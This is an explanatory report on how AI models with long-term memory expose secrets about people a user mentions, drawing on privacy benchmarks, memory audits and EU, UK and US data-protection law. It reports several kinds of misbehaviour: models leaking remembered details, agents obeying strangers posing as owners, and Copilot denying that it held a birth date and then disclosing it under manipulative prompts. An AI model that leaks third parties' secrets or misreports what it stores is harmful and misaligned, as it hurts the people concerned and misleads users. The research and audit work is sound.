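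The main score is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, across all tasks and five attempts at each. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 14.8%, and Qwen-3 32B highest, at 69.1%. GPT-5 scored 25.1%, o3 38.5% and Mistral 7B 56.9%. Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 44% and 47%.

With one attempt at each task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts after the first task and 9.6% after 40, or up to about 14 facts per user. The rate reached 25.1% only with five attempts at each task, because the model leaked different facts when it repeated a task. This rate is a share of the facts, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages contained something inappropriate.

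A small risk in each message adds up over many messages. If a fact has a probability *p* of slipping into each message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per message, the chance after 40 messages is about 33%. Dan's secret only has to get out once, so a few drafts that leave it out shouldn't reassure Maya much.

Some models kept more information private by saying less. GPT-4o included only 44% of the facts its messages needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Models also tended to pick the right subject but give too much detail about it. In Maya's case, a message could correctly explain the drinks but also mention the arrest.

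Telling GPT-5 to be more careful about privacy made it leave out necessary facts along with the inappropriate ones. It also leaked more when its memory held more inappropriate facts, even though the number of necessary facts stayed the same. An assistant with years of memories about Maya may therefore be riskier to use for writing a letter than a new one.

The test is harsher than ordinary drafting in some ways. The models were instructed to consider the memories when writing, and no user could delete a bad sentence. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. But the test may be too lenient about people like Dan, because it treats every fact as part of the user's own life. Some of the invented events, such as a spouse's infidelity, involve someone else, but the results don't show whether the models handled those more or less carefully.

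Newer work suggests that training considerably affects how often models reveal remembered details inappropriately. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model inappropriately revealed about 26% of the *CIMemories* facts after 48 tasks, and the researchers' training method kept the figure below 5%. Training can also make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be helpful may start volunteering remembered details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS*, which covers remembered preferences rather than secrets, similarly finds that models which follow a user's preferences more closely also inappropriately apply them more often in messages to third parties.

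### A message that only hints

A draft can reveal that Dan was in rehab without mentioning it. Most relatives would guess from "We're keeping lunch alcohol-free now that Dan's home."

*InferPriv* measures this kind of hint. The researchers gave five recent models the memories of ten invented people, adding records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, flights, meals and a meeting. The researchers scored only cases where a model could complete the task without acting on the sensitive fact. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each reply and made up to three guesses about the person who wrote it.

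The table shows how often at least one of five replies named the fact, and how often at least one let the guesser work it out. The second figure includes replies that stated the fact openly. The researchers also subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the same fact when it wasn't in memory.

| Model | Named | Guessed | Named, after a privacy instruction | Guessed, after a privacy instruction |
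|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the instruction not to overshare and to include only what the recipient needed, three of the five models almost never stated the fact, and all five still completed at least 90% of the tasks properly. That is encouraging, although there is less reason to discuss someone's health when booking a hotel than in many of the *CIMemories* tasks.

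The hints were harder to stop because they came from trying to meet the user's needs. A model asked for food without added salt for a user with high blood pressure, and for a quiet room with blackout curtains for a user with insomnia. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer made it name the fact less often but had much less effect on whether the fact could be guessed.

Removing the condition's name from memory didn't help much either. With the privacy instruction, the guesser's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases when the records left out the name and 21.0% when they usually included it. The records without the name still contained clues such as insulin and glucose monitors. Similarly, a note that drops the word "rehab" but keeps the clinic's address and visiting hours may still reveal the detail. The result is weaker evidence about a note like "Family dinners are alcohol-free", which leaves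 out such clues.

None of these rates applies directly to Dan. The researchers told the guesser to guess only about the writer, not about relatives or other people. A reply from Maya that made Dan's addiction obvious would therefore not count as a leak, unless the guesser thought the addiction was Maya's.

The guesser also knew nothing about the family. Dan's mother may remember that he stopped answering his phone in spring and missed a birthday, so she could understand a hint that a hotel clerk would miss. But she might instead take "alcohol-free" to mean that somebody is pregnant.

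### When the assistant sends the email itself

If an assistant can send messages as well as draft them, Maya may not get the chance to delete anything.

The best evidence comes from *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. In June and July 2026, the researchers opened free accounts for two invented people and gave the assistants 83 personal details about each. In some accounts, the person mentioned the details while asking for ordinary help. In others, the person asked for help with pasted text, such as an email, that contained phrases like "remember this".

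The researchers ran the email test only on Gemini because the other assistants didn't send emails on their own during the experiments. They counted a leak when a remembered detail reached the recipient's inbox without having appeared in the current chat, which happened in 31.9% of attempts. Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 details (71%) at least once, including a home address, relatives' names, a miscarriage and heavy drinking with blackouts. It leaked only 10% of identifiers such as passport numbers.

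The result shows that such leaks are possible, but 31.9% isn't an estimate of how often Gemini reveals secrets in normal emails. The details had entered the accounts through pasted text with memory cues, which made Gemini store more. The researchers also assumed that the disclosure was triggered by a hostile or careless prompt, such as one hidden in content that looked harmless to the user, whereas Maya's request to email the cousins is neither hostile nor careless.

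The bigger limitation for Dan is that the invented people disclosed only their own information. The 83 details include relatives' names and a mother's maiden name, but the illnesses, the rehab and the criminal record all belong to the account holder. The audit therefore gives no rate for a friend's or a brother's secrets, which Gemini might treat more or less cautiously than the user's own.

An agent can also find out things about Dan that Maya never told it. Chen and colleagues review work by Minje Kim and Keeheon Lee on agents that can read a person's messages, emails, calendar and documents. Such an agent can infer something sensitive about the people around its user by combining traces from several places. In Maya's case, the traces could be a clinic's receipt, a cancelled lunch and a calendar entry for a court date.

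Someone might also extract the information by writing to the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study that Chen and colleagues review, personal agents sometimes accepted superficial signs that a stranger was their owner, and social pressure could lead them to look things up or send messages. Dan's ex could try this on Maya's agent, but we can only guess whether it would work on the agents people use today.

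### Sharing an account, a speaker or a screen

If two people share an assistant account, one can learn what the other told it without anyone sending a message. Maya might share a subscription with her husband to save money. When he asks for a wine to go with Sunday lunch, the assistant mentions that Dan is in recovery. He wasn't prying, and Maya hadn't told him, but the account stores details from both of their chats in one memory.

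Ji Eun Song and colleagues studied people who share AI chatbot accounts. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, some left out sensitive details, edited their prompts, deleted their history or moved to a private account because they expected others to look. Some members did look, to check that people were following the rules. This is good evidence that people read each other's chats, but the summary doesn't give a rate. The precautions may protect the user better than the person mentioned, since someone who deletes a question about their own drinking might not delete one about a brother's.

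Parents can read what their children tell an AI assistant. A study by Shirley Zhang and colleagues, also in the review, found that some parents inspect their children's histories, screen their prompts or require permission to use AI. A boy who asks how to support a friend who has just come out could therefore reveal to his mother a secret the friend would not have chosen to tell her. If he asks about a friend who is self-harming, the same access might get that friend help, even though that friend would not have chosen to tell her either.

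Voice assistants add another risk because they may not know who is speaking. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which models could reveal one person's private disclosure when a second person asked about it later in the same conversation. People with similar voices could also pass for each other. Dan's mother might learn the detail just by asking a smart speaker in the kitchen about the party.

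Group chats are risky too. The review cites *MuPPET*, a test in which models leaked more in conversations with several people than in comparable conversations with one. A leak in a group chat also reaches everyone at once. If the family adds an assistant with access to Maya's saved memory to its group chat, she can't remove a sensitive detail from a reply before the others see it.

Several platforms let a user deliberately share a whole conversation for someone else to read or continue. Maya might send her mother the chat with the party plan, forgetting that it opens with a sentence about Dan's rehab and arrest.

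Even less has to go wrong for someone to learn a detail by glimpsing a screen. Suppose Maya is sharing her screen at work when she asks the assistant to tidy a rota, and it suggests that she is tired because of her brother, Dan. Her colleagues now know something about him. Tests have shown that models bring unrelated memories into answers, so the assistant's remark is plausible, but it is conjecture that a colleague would read and understand it. A colleague who went to school with Dan would be more likely to remember the remark than one who has never met him.

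### Someone else with access

A partner who knows Maya's passcode, or an intruder who has stolen her password, could see everything in her account that she can. Long-term memory would let them ask the assistant about Dan instead of reading through years of chats.

They might even learn more than Maya thinks is there. *FORGETMENOT* compared what each assistant had stored with what it showed in its memory settings. It counted a detail as stored if the detail appeared in those settings or if the assistant correctly answered a direct question about it after the researchers had deleted the chats. The researchers then deleted the memories as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table gives the results for the accounts where the details had been mentioned in ordinary chats. Replika's first figure comes from the average for all five.

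| Assistant | Details stored | Details shown in memory settings | Direct questions answered correctly after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |
| Replika | About 59% | 38.6% | 13.4% |

Asking ChatGPT what it remembered brought up 31% of the details, but asking about them one at a time brought up 71%. So even if Maya checks her settings and sees nothing about Dan, somebody who asks a specific question about him may still get an answer. The researchers also tried more manipulative prompts, which sometimes drew out details that plain questions had missed. Copilot, for example, denied having a birth date in its memory, then gave it in response to one of these prompts.

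ChatGPT stored 91% of the health details, 86% of those about family and relationships, and all of the "sensitive events", which include divorce and drug rehabilitation. Claude stored fewer details overall but kept all the financial ones. In the accounts with pasted text, it acknowledged saving family details in 48% of attempts and health details in only 3%, which suggests that it treated the two differently. If Claude classifies "Maya's brother is in rehab" as family information, Dan may get less protection than Maya would for the same illness, though this is speculation. The tests also took place before Anthropic announced its current exclusions in August, so Claude may now behave differently.

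Handing an old account to someone else could expose sensitive details even after deletion. After the researchers had deleted everything they could, ChatGPT still had information about one invented person's coming out, estrangement from their parents and drug use. But the study used only two invented people, and its results were inconsistent. Copilot's figure fell from 23.8% to 1.9% in the accounts with pasted text, while Claude's rose from 0.6% to 5.0% and Gemini's from zero to 7.9%. More details might have disappeared if the researchers had waited longer. The researchers chose unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely, though an assistant could still guess something like a relationship status.

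None of this measures how often partners or intruders look for a relative's secrets. An intruder would probably be more interested in Maya's bank details. But an intruder who found the note could blackmail Dan, who has more to lose than Maya if it is exposed and no reason to suspect where the information came from.

A court could order the information to be disclosed, as the OECD essay discussed earlier warns. Suppose Dan and his ex are in a dispute over their son, and her lawyer learns that Maya has been asking an assistant for advice about Dan. If the court ordered disclosure, the lawyers, the judge and Dan's ex could read the message about the party, and anyone else could read it if it became part of a public file.

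It is harder to predict how a court would treat the memory note. Maya's original message shows when and why she wrote it. A note that reads "Brother Dan is back in rehab after an arrest" leaves out both, and it could look like a considered record when it came from half a sentence in a message about drinks. A careful judge would want to see the original. Maya may have deleted it, but a court might still be able to obtain it because providers retain some material after deletion.

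### When the reader is Dan, or someone to be afraid of

Sometimes the detail reaches the person it concerns, as has already happened with shared accounts. Chen and colleagues report from Song's study that when one person asked a chatbot for advice about a disagreement with someone who could read the conversation, the private prompts could later be used in a direct confrontation between them.

Dan could learn from the Christmas invitation that Maya told the assistant about his relapse. If the invitation goes to the whole family and thanks everyone for skipping the wine "while Dan recovers", his mother learns about the relapse at the same time, and he can no longer choose how to tell her. Maya may not have realised that the assistant still had the information, but she would find that hard to explain to him.

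A disclosure could do much more harm than an awkward lunch if it outs someone to their family. The mother who read about her son's gay friend might mention it to the friend's parents, believing they already knew. In the *FORGETMENOT* email test, Gemini disclosed the coming-out of an invented person whose family already knew, but a real friend's family might learn the news from the email itself.

In cases of domestic violence, a detail that nobody would call sensitive can be dangerous. Suppose a woman's sister has left a violent husband and is staying with her. The woman's assistant handles her messages and remembers the sister's visits to help plan meals. The husband writes to the woman to ask whether his wife is free on Friday. Trying to be helpful, the assistant might reply that the sister can't make it because she is staying at the house until Sunday, which would tell him where to find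 her. That reply would pass *InferPriv*'s test, which checks for health conditions, religion and money trouble.

Forgetting what the sister said about her husband wouldn't solve this, because knowing about his violence gives the assistant a reason to refuse him. If it remembered only the sleeping arrangements, it might treat his question about his wife's weekend as ordinary and answer it.

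## What rights does the law give the person mentioned?

Dan could ask Maya to delete the note about his rehab and arrest. If she refuses, or he would rather not raise it with her, he could ask the company that runs her assistant. The GDPR protects anyone whose data a company handles, so in the EU Dan has rights even without an account. It's less clear whether he can use them, because courts and regulators have said very little about assistants' memory.

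### Is "User's brother" personal data?

The GDPR covers only information about an identified or identifiable person. A note with Dan's name in it qualifies, but "User's brother is in rehab" doesn't name anyone, so it qualifies only if the brother can be identified in some other way.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines on anonymous data in July 2026. According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026), the draft treats a person as identifiable if someone could distinguish them from others by means they are reasonably likely to use, including information available from a third party. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for an organisation that can re-identify people and anonymous for one that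 can't.

A researcher who saw only the line about the brother, without knowing whose account it came from, probably couldn't identify Dan. But Maya's provider usually has her email address and may have other chats in which she names him, so the note is very likely personal data for the provider.

The note "Family dinners are alcohol-free" probably isn't personal data. Under the draft guidelines, information can relate to someone through its purpose or effect, but this note would fit any family that doesn't drink.

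### Does the household exemption cover the company too?

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts people who handle data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, part of the law's explanatory preamble, gives private correspondence and address lists as examples. When the European Commission first proposed the exemption for an earlier directive, it gave the example of a personal electronic diary.

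The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer put up web pages about her colleagues, including the fact that one had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. The court held that this fact was health data and that the exemption didn't apply, because anyone on the internet could read the pages. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man installed a camera after attacks on his house. He couldn't use the exemption either, because the camera also filmed a public footpath and the house opposite.

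But the court also said in *Ryneš* that letters and address books are personal even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives. Maya's message is much more like a letter than a website or a street camera, so she is probably exempt. She could lose the exemption if she posted the chat publicly, or if she were a manager typing the same thing about an employee.

The exemption covers only natural persons, so the company can't claim it. Recital 18 adds that the GDPR still applies to those who "provide the means for processing personal data for such personal or household activities".

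The company could still argue that it merely hosts Maya's notes for her. Under the GDPR, that would make it a processor, which only handles data on behalf of a controller. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and people send their requests for access or deletion to the controller. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have to answer Dan's request, because Maya is exempt.

This argument is weak when the assistant saves details without being asked. Maya asked for a party plan, and a system designed by the provider selected Dan's rehab for storage. The argument is somewhat stronger if she told the assistant to remember it. But OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) describes memory as OpenAI's own activity, justified partly by OpenAI's own interests, as a controller would.

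Regulators have generally treated OpenAI as the controller for ChatGPT. In a report on the service, the EDPB (2024) says that several national authorities had opened investigations into OpenAI in that role. The EDPB also warns against using terms to shift responsibility to users for what they type.

However, *Data subjects as controllers*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes how Dan could still have nobody to ask. In the Hamburg data protection authority's view, a chatbot's provider wouldn't have to answer requests about what users type or what the chatbot replies. The household exemption often means users don't have to answer them either. The article calls this a gap in data protection. No court or authority appears to have decided who is the controller of a note in a consumer assistant's memory.

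### What would justify keeping the note?

If the provider is the controller, it needs a legal basis under Article 6. For memory, OpenAI relies on its contract with the user and on legitimate interests. The contract isn't a basis for processing Dan's data because he isn't a party to it. Google's reliance on consent for Gemini's memory has the same problem, since the consent comes from Maya, not Dan.

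That leaves legitimate interests, for which the EDPB (2024) sets out the usual test in an opinion on AI models. The company must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the other person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. Helping Maya plan Christmas dinner is a legitimate interest. But the assistant can leave wine off the menu without knowing about the arrest, so the full note may fail the necessity step before the company weighs Dan's interests against Maya's.

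Information about Dan's rehab also falls under Article 9, which bans the use of special category data, even for a legitimate interest, unless an exception applies. He hasn't given explicit consent or made his rehab public, and the exceptions for medical care and legal claims don't cover planning a dinner menu.

A literal reading of Article 9 could outlaw most chats about a sick relative, because an assistant that answers Maya's question handles Dan's health data even if it keeps none of it afterwards. Providers might cite *GC and Others* (2019), a Court of Justice ruling about search engines. The court held that the ban applied to search engines, but that they could comply by checking a link when the person concerned asked for its removal, without vetting every page beforehand.

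However, a search engine links to pages that other people wrote, whereas the assistant itself wrote the note about Dan. Hunton reports that the EDPB, in separate draft guidelines on web scraping, accepts that such rulings may help when companies collect sensitive data incidentally. But the EDPB stresses that there is no general exemption.

Article 10 is stricter about criminal records. A company may use data about convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. In *GC and Others*, the court said this covers information about an investigation or a trial even if nobody proves the offence, so Dan's arrest probably counts. Article 10 has no exception for consent, so Anthropic's refusal to let users save criminal history in Claude's memory may also be a sensible legal precaution.

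An assistant can break these rules with a note that never mentions illness or sexuality. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian ethics commission that published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The Court of Justice held that a partner's name is special category data because it can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. The table applies this ruling to some possible notes.

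| Note | Article 9: health or sexual orientation | Article 10: criminal offences |
|---|---|---|
| "Maya's brother Dan is back in rehab after an arrest." | Yes | Probably, because of the arrest |
| "Maya's friend Tom is bringing his boyfriend to lunch." | Yes, by inference | No |
| "No alcohol at family events because of Dan." | Arguable | No |
| "Family dinners are alcohol-free." | Probably not | No |

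The ruling could help Tom, but its limits are unclear. A note that a user's brother is married to a woman called Anna also indicates his sexual orientation. If that makes the note special category data, a provider could hardly let an assistant remember anyone's spouse. The ruling concerned publication on a website, so a court might treat a private note differently.

### Does anyone have to tell Dan?

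Article 14 covers data that a company got from someone other than the person the data describes. The company must tell the person described what kind of data it has, why it has it, where it came from and what rights they have, normally within a month. On its face, this means Maya's provider should send Dan this information.

The main exception applies when giving notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The provider probably doesn't have Dan's address and would have to collect more data about him to find it. If the exception applies, the provider must still protect his interests in other ways, such as by publishing a general notice. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, accept this exception for some scraping, where a company may have data on millions of strangers. A provider would probably argue that the exception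 also covers everyone its users mention.

The argument is weaker if Maya has connected her contacts, because the provider may then have Dan's email address. But a message to Dan saying "Your sister has told us about your rehab" would expose Maya's private conversation. If a woman asked for advice about a violent husband, a message to him could put her in danger. Article 14 also excuses a company from giving notice if doing so would seriously impair the purpose of using the data, and this might cover the woman's case.

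Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, among others, has reviewed about 180 AI products and services, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026). The DPC told companies that a later explanation doesn't excuse failing to inform people beforehand, and it listed Article 14 among the relevant duties. A company could easily publish a general notice about "people our users mention", but Dan would have no reason to read it.

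### Can Dan see the note or have it deleted?

If the provider is the controller, Article 15 lets Dan ask whether it has data about him and request a copy, and Article 17 lets him ask for deletion. Garimella therefore overstates the law when he writes that the people mentioned in ChatGPT's saved memories "cannot request deletion". But he is right that they have no way of knowing the notes exist, and even if Dan had guessed, his request would be difficult to carry out.

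Suppose Dan sends the provider his name and asks what it holds about him. Searching every account for "Dan" would turn up many other Dans and miss every note that says only "brother". It would also mean searching millions of people's private chats to answer one request. Under Article 11, a company that can't identify someone in its data doesn't have to grant such requests unless the person supplies information that lets the company identify them.

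Dan could give the provider Maya's name and email address, which would leave it only one account to search. His passport would prove who he is, but not that he is the brother mentioned in the note. He would also have to explain what he was looking for, which might tell the provider more about his rehab than it already knew.

Maya has rights here too, because the note is partly about her family life and her chats are private communications. Under Article 15, giving Dan a copy must not harm other people's rights and freedoms. Under Recital 63, a company shouldn't refuse all information for this reason, so the provider might give Dan a summary. But because he named the account, even confirming that the provider has health data about him would tell him that Maya had been talking about his health. Article 15 also entitles him to any available information about the source of the data, which in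 this case is his sister.

Anyone could make the same kind of request to check up on a relative. A violent husband could name his wife's account and ask what the assistant knows about him. The provider can't easily tell his request from Dan's, so it has good reason to be cautious about granting either.

Deletion raises fewer problems because the provider could delete a note without showing it to Dan. He could argue that the provider no longer needs the note because the party is over, or that it had no valid reason under Article 9 to keep it. He could also object to the use of his data, and the provider would then need compelling grounds to keep using it.

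Maya's original message is harder to delete than the system's note summarizing it, because she wrote the message and Article 17 has an exception for freedom of expression. Removing the note would interfere less with anything she said. Another exception protects data needed for legal claims, which could matter to a woman who keeps a record of her ex-husband's violence for a custody case.

A case about a baptismal register suggests how partial deletion might work. After leaving the Catholic Church, a man wanted the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from the register. The diocese only crossed out his entry, which was still legible. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's update, reports the October opinion of Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice. She thinks the man may seek erasure. If the national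 court agrees, the Church must obscure the details that identify him but could keep the date and place of the baptism.

By the same reasoning, a provider could delete the record of Dan's rehab and keep the rule about alcohol. But Medina's opinion doesn't bind the court. A diocese also knows which page of the register to look at, whereas in tests, assistants have sometimes remembered details even after users deleted everything they could.

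### What can someone without an account request from OpenAI?

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a request that anyone, with or without an account, can make about personal information in ChatGPT's responses. The page says this information comes from text on the public internet or from a web search, and doesn't mention memory.

The form asks for the personal details that appear, links to the chats where they appear, reasons for removing them, a contact address and proof of identity. Dan can't get a link to a chat in Maya's account unless she gives him one. If she is willing to do that, she could probably delete the note herself.

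If OpenAI did consider his request, several of its criteria would favour Dan. It looks at whether someone is a private individual, how sensitive the information is, whether it is out of date and how it might affect the person's future. For criminal allegations, it may consider whether the information reflects the outcome of the case. OpenAI also says it can't independently investigate disputed facts, so Dan would need documents to show that the police had dropped the charges.

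Even a successful request might leave the note unchanged. OpenAI describes the remedy as preventing information from appearing in responses, but a remembered detail can influence advice about Dan without appearing in it.

He could instead send an ordinary request for access or deletion through OpenAI's privacy portal or by email. The Europe privacy policy describes these rights broadly enough to include memory, but it directs people to their account's own tools first and is addressed to "you" throughout. OpenAI does acknowledge one group of people who don't use its services, the contacts in address books that users upload, and the policy links to an explanation of what it does with their details. Dan would be in that group if Maya uploaded his phone number, though the number is much less sensitive than his rehab.

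If OpenAI refused, Dan could complain to his national authority, which would probably pass the case to the DPC, the lead regulator. Such a complaint might lead to the first decision on assistant memory.

### Regulators' guidance on agents and memory

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, has written about memory in the most detail. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) tells organisations to keep only what they need in an agent's memory, and this limit covers information about third parties. It notes that logs may contain data about people who have nothing to do with the task. It also says memory should be designed from the start to let people exercise all their GDPR rights, including access, correction and deletion.

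All of this would help Dan, but the AEPD's guidance expressly excludes agents people use at home. It says only that home use may also raise compliance issues. If Maya's employer ran the assistant, Dan could rely on much clearer advice.

The Data Protection Commission's *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) covers consumer products. It came out on 4 December, after weeks of talks with technology companies. The DPC says that people who write to someone who uses an AI agent are unlikely to know that the agent can read their messages. It calls training models on private communications "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and says this doesn't comply with the GDPR. Several companies that had planned to train models this way have promised not to.

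The reference to non-users is encouraging for Dan, but the statement covers only training. A company can keep its promise to the DPC and still let its assistant store a note about a cousin's diagnosis from an email. The DPC says it will continue to assess other issues with agents and personalised tools. Its longer review of AI supervision, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), came out in September. By then the DPC had dealt with five companies' agent launches in the EU and, as ITPro reports, saw no clear common themes beyond a lack of transparency and clarity.

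The Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on AI agents in Brussels in November. According to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana* (2026), the resolution reaffirms existing data protection duties and the importance of human oversight.

### Would the digital omnibus change this?

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of its digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. As of late November, the European Parliament hadn't adopted its own position, so none of the changes was law.

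Some of the proposed changes would affect Dan's claim. The Council of the EU would keep the definition of personal data, but a Council paper describes a new Article 29a on when someone is identifiable. Like the EDPB's draft guidelines, it refers to the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, so the answer for "User's brother" should be the same under both. The Council would also ease the duty to inform people in certain low-risk situations and simplify how companies handle excessive requests. A note about rehab hardly seems low-risk, but a provider might well call a request to search someone else's account excessive.

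The proposed exception for sensitive data in AI could matter more. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's update says the exception would apply to certain cases of developing and operating AI systems, with safeguards from the Council. A provider could argue that memory is part of operating such a system. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supports the exception, describes it as covering special category data that turns up incidentally in training. A note that the assistant chose to write isn't incidental, so the exception ought not to cover it, but that will depend on the final wording.

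### The UK, California and New York

The UK has kept most of the GDPR, including the household exemption. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18 UK GDPR* reproduces the British text, which has the same sentence about companies that provide the means for household activities. UK law is clearer than EU law on criminal allegations because the Data Protection Act 2018 expressly includes them. Its access rights are weaker, because companies have had to make only a reasonable and proportionate search since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and they can usually withhold information that identifies somebody else unless disclosure would be reasonable.

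The UK regulator, the ICO, plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, written for the ICO by Malcolm (2026), says that agents may gain access to a third party's information and that some questions about how the law applies are new. The ICO is also researching how general-purpose chatbots personalise their answers. For now, it suggests that people like Maya learn how to delete what an assistant remembers and think carefully before sharing information about other people.

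California's main privacy law, the CCPA, gives rights to "consumers", which it defines as residents of the state, so Dan wouldn't have to be a customer. He could ask a large company what it had collected about him. But he could demand deletion only of information that the company collected from him, and the information in the note came from Maya. Requests to see, correct or delete specific information also don't cover what a business maintains on another person's behalf, and a provider could argue that it keeps the note for Maya. The California statute supports that argument fairly directly, whereas in the EU it depends on an unsettled reading of the GDPR.

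New York has a law on chatbot memory, but it covers only minors who use AI companions. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, operators may not use a user's health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a teenager tells a companion chatbot about her own self-harm, for example, it can't bring that up the following week. Protection for a friend whose self-harm she mentions may depend on whether a court considers that "a user's" information.

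## What rule would protect the person mentioned and keep the assistant useful?

Dan's legal rights are hard to use, so in practice his best protection is an assistant that stores less about him. The table compares six rules the designers could choose, using as examples Dan and three other people Maya has discussed with the assistant.

Maya's friend Leo has told her that he is gay, but his parents don't know. Her sister Ruth is in a custody dispute, and Maya is drafting a witness statement for the hearing on 14 January. Last night her friend Nina texted that she didn't want to be alive any more, and Maya asked the assistant how to reply.

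| Rule | What the assistant keeps | What it loses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing about other people | Only facts about Maya | Birthdays, allergies, Ruth's hearing date and the reason to worry about Nina | The provider |
| Leave out sensitive categories, whoever they concern | Names, birthdays and probably Ruth's custody case | Dan's rehab and arrest, Leo's sexuality, Nina's message | The provider, by writing the list |
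| Store the consequence and drop the fact | "Mum's 60th is alcohol-free", "Keep 14 January free", "Check on Nina this week" | The reasons, and the details for Ruth's statement | The model, when it writes the note |
| Store the fact with a label saying whom it concerns and who may hear it | All four facts | Nothing that Maya needs | Usually Maya, by setting who may hear what |
| Let the fact expire | All four facts, for a while | Anything still relevant after the deadline | Whoever sets the deadline |
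| Ask Maya first | What she approves | What she turns down | Maya |

Nobody seems to have tested these rules against one another, so the table describes each one as if the assistant followed it perfectly. The table covers only memory notes. Any of the rules would fail if the assistant could still find the original message by searching Maya's old chats.

### Leaving the detail out

Storing nothing about other people is the easiest rule to explain, and it works well in Leo's case, since Maya will rarely need help that depends on his sexuality.

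It works badly for Nina. The assistant could read her message in last night's chat under any memory rule. But if Maya opens a new chat this evening and asks whether it would be rude to cancel dinner with Nina, the assistant, without a note, will probably treat this as a question about manners.

The rule is also hard on carers. The man who manages his father's medicines would have to type in the diagnosis (say, Parkinson's) every day before he could ask anything useful. He would probably paste the same paragraph into every chat, which would leave dozens of copies of the diagnosis in his history instead of one note that he could delete.

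A rule that keeps only sensitive categories out of memory would let the assistant remember that a toddler loves jellyfish. If those categories include everyone's health, not just the user's, the rule also protects Dan and avoids the ambiguity in the providers' current statements. But it doesn't help the carer, because he needs the assistant to remember details about his father's health.

It also depends on a good list of sensitive topics. A custody dispute is neither a health condition nor a criminal offence, so a list copied from the GDPR could let the assistant store everything Maya writes about Ruth, including her ex's claim that she leaves the children alone at night. Adding family disputes to the list would fix that, but Maya would then have to explain the case again each time she worked on the statement.

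The provider could solve the carer's problem more simply by letting him make an exception for one named person, so that the assistant remembers his father's medical information but still leaves out everyone else's. This would be much narrower than Claude's current single setting for all sensitive topics.

### Keeping only the consequence

This rule suits Dan best, because all Maya needs to plan around his rehab is a note about the drinks.

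A diagnosis of Parkinson's has too many consequences to list in advance. It may affect what the father can eat, which medicines he can take together and whether he should climb a ladder. The assistant can't predict which of these his son will ask about, so it needs the diagnosis itself.

Ruth's case falls in between. The note "Keep 14 January free" is enough to plan Maya's month but doesn't help with the witness statement. "Check on Nina this week" might prompt a useful reminder, but an assistant that doesn't know the reason could suggest sending her a funny video.

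In Leo's case, the consequence can give away the fact. "Don't ask Leo about girlfriends in front of his parents" doesn't mention his sexuality, but most people would guess it. If the assistant can't write a consequence that hides the secret, it should write nothing.

This rule also relies on the model to choose the right consequence to record. The model may turn one alcohol-free party into a permanent family policy, or reduce Dan's arrest to a note that he can't be trusted with money. That note would be worse for Dan than the original fact, because it wouldn't show where the judgement came from.

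### Labels that give the secret away

A label could identify Dan as the subject of a fact and Maya as the only person who may hear it. If the assistant followed the label, it could advise Maya about her brother without mentioning his rehab in an email to their cousins. It would also be less likely to mistake Dan's illness for hers. Of the six rules, this one keeps the most useful information.

But it also keeps the whole secret in Maya's account, where a partner with her passcode could read it. Locking the note wouldn't solve this if its label were "Leo, sexuality, never mention to his parents", because the label would give away the secret.

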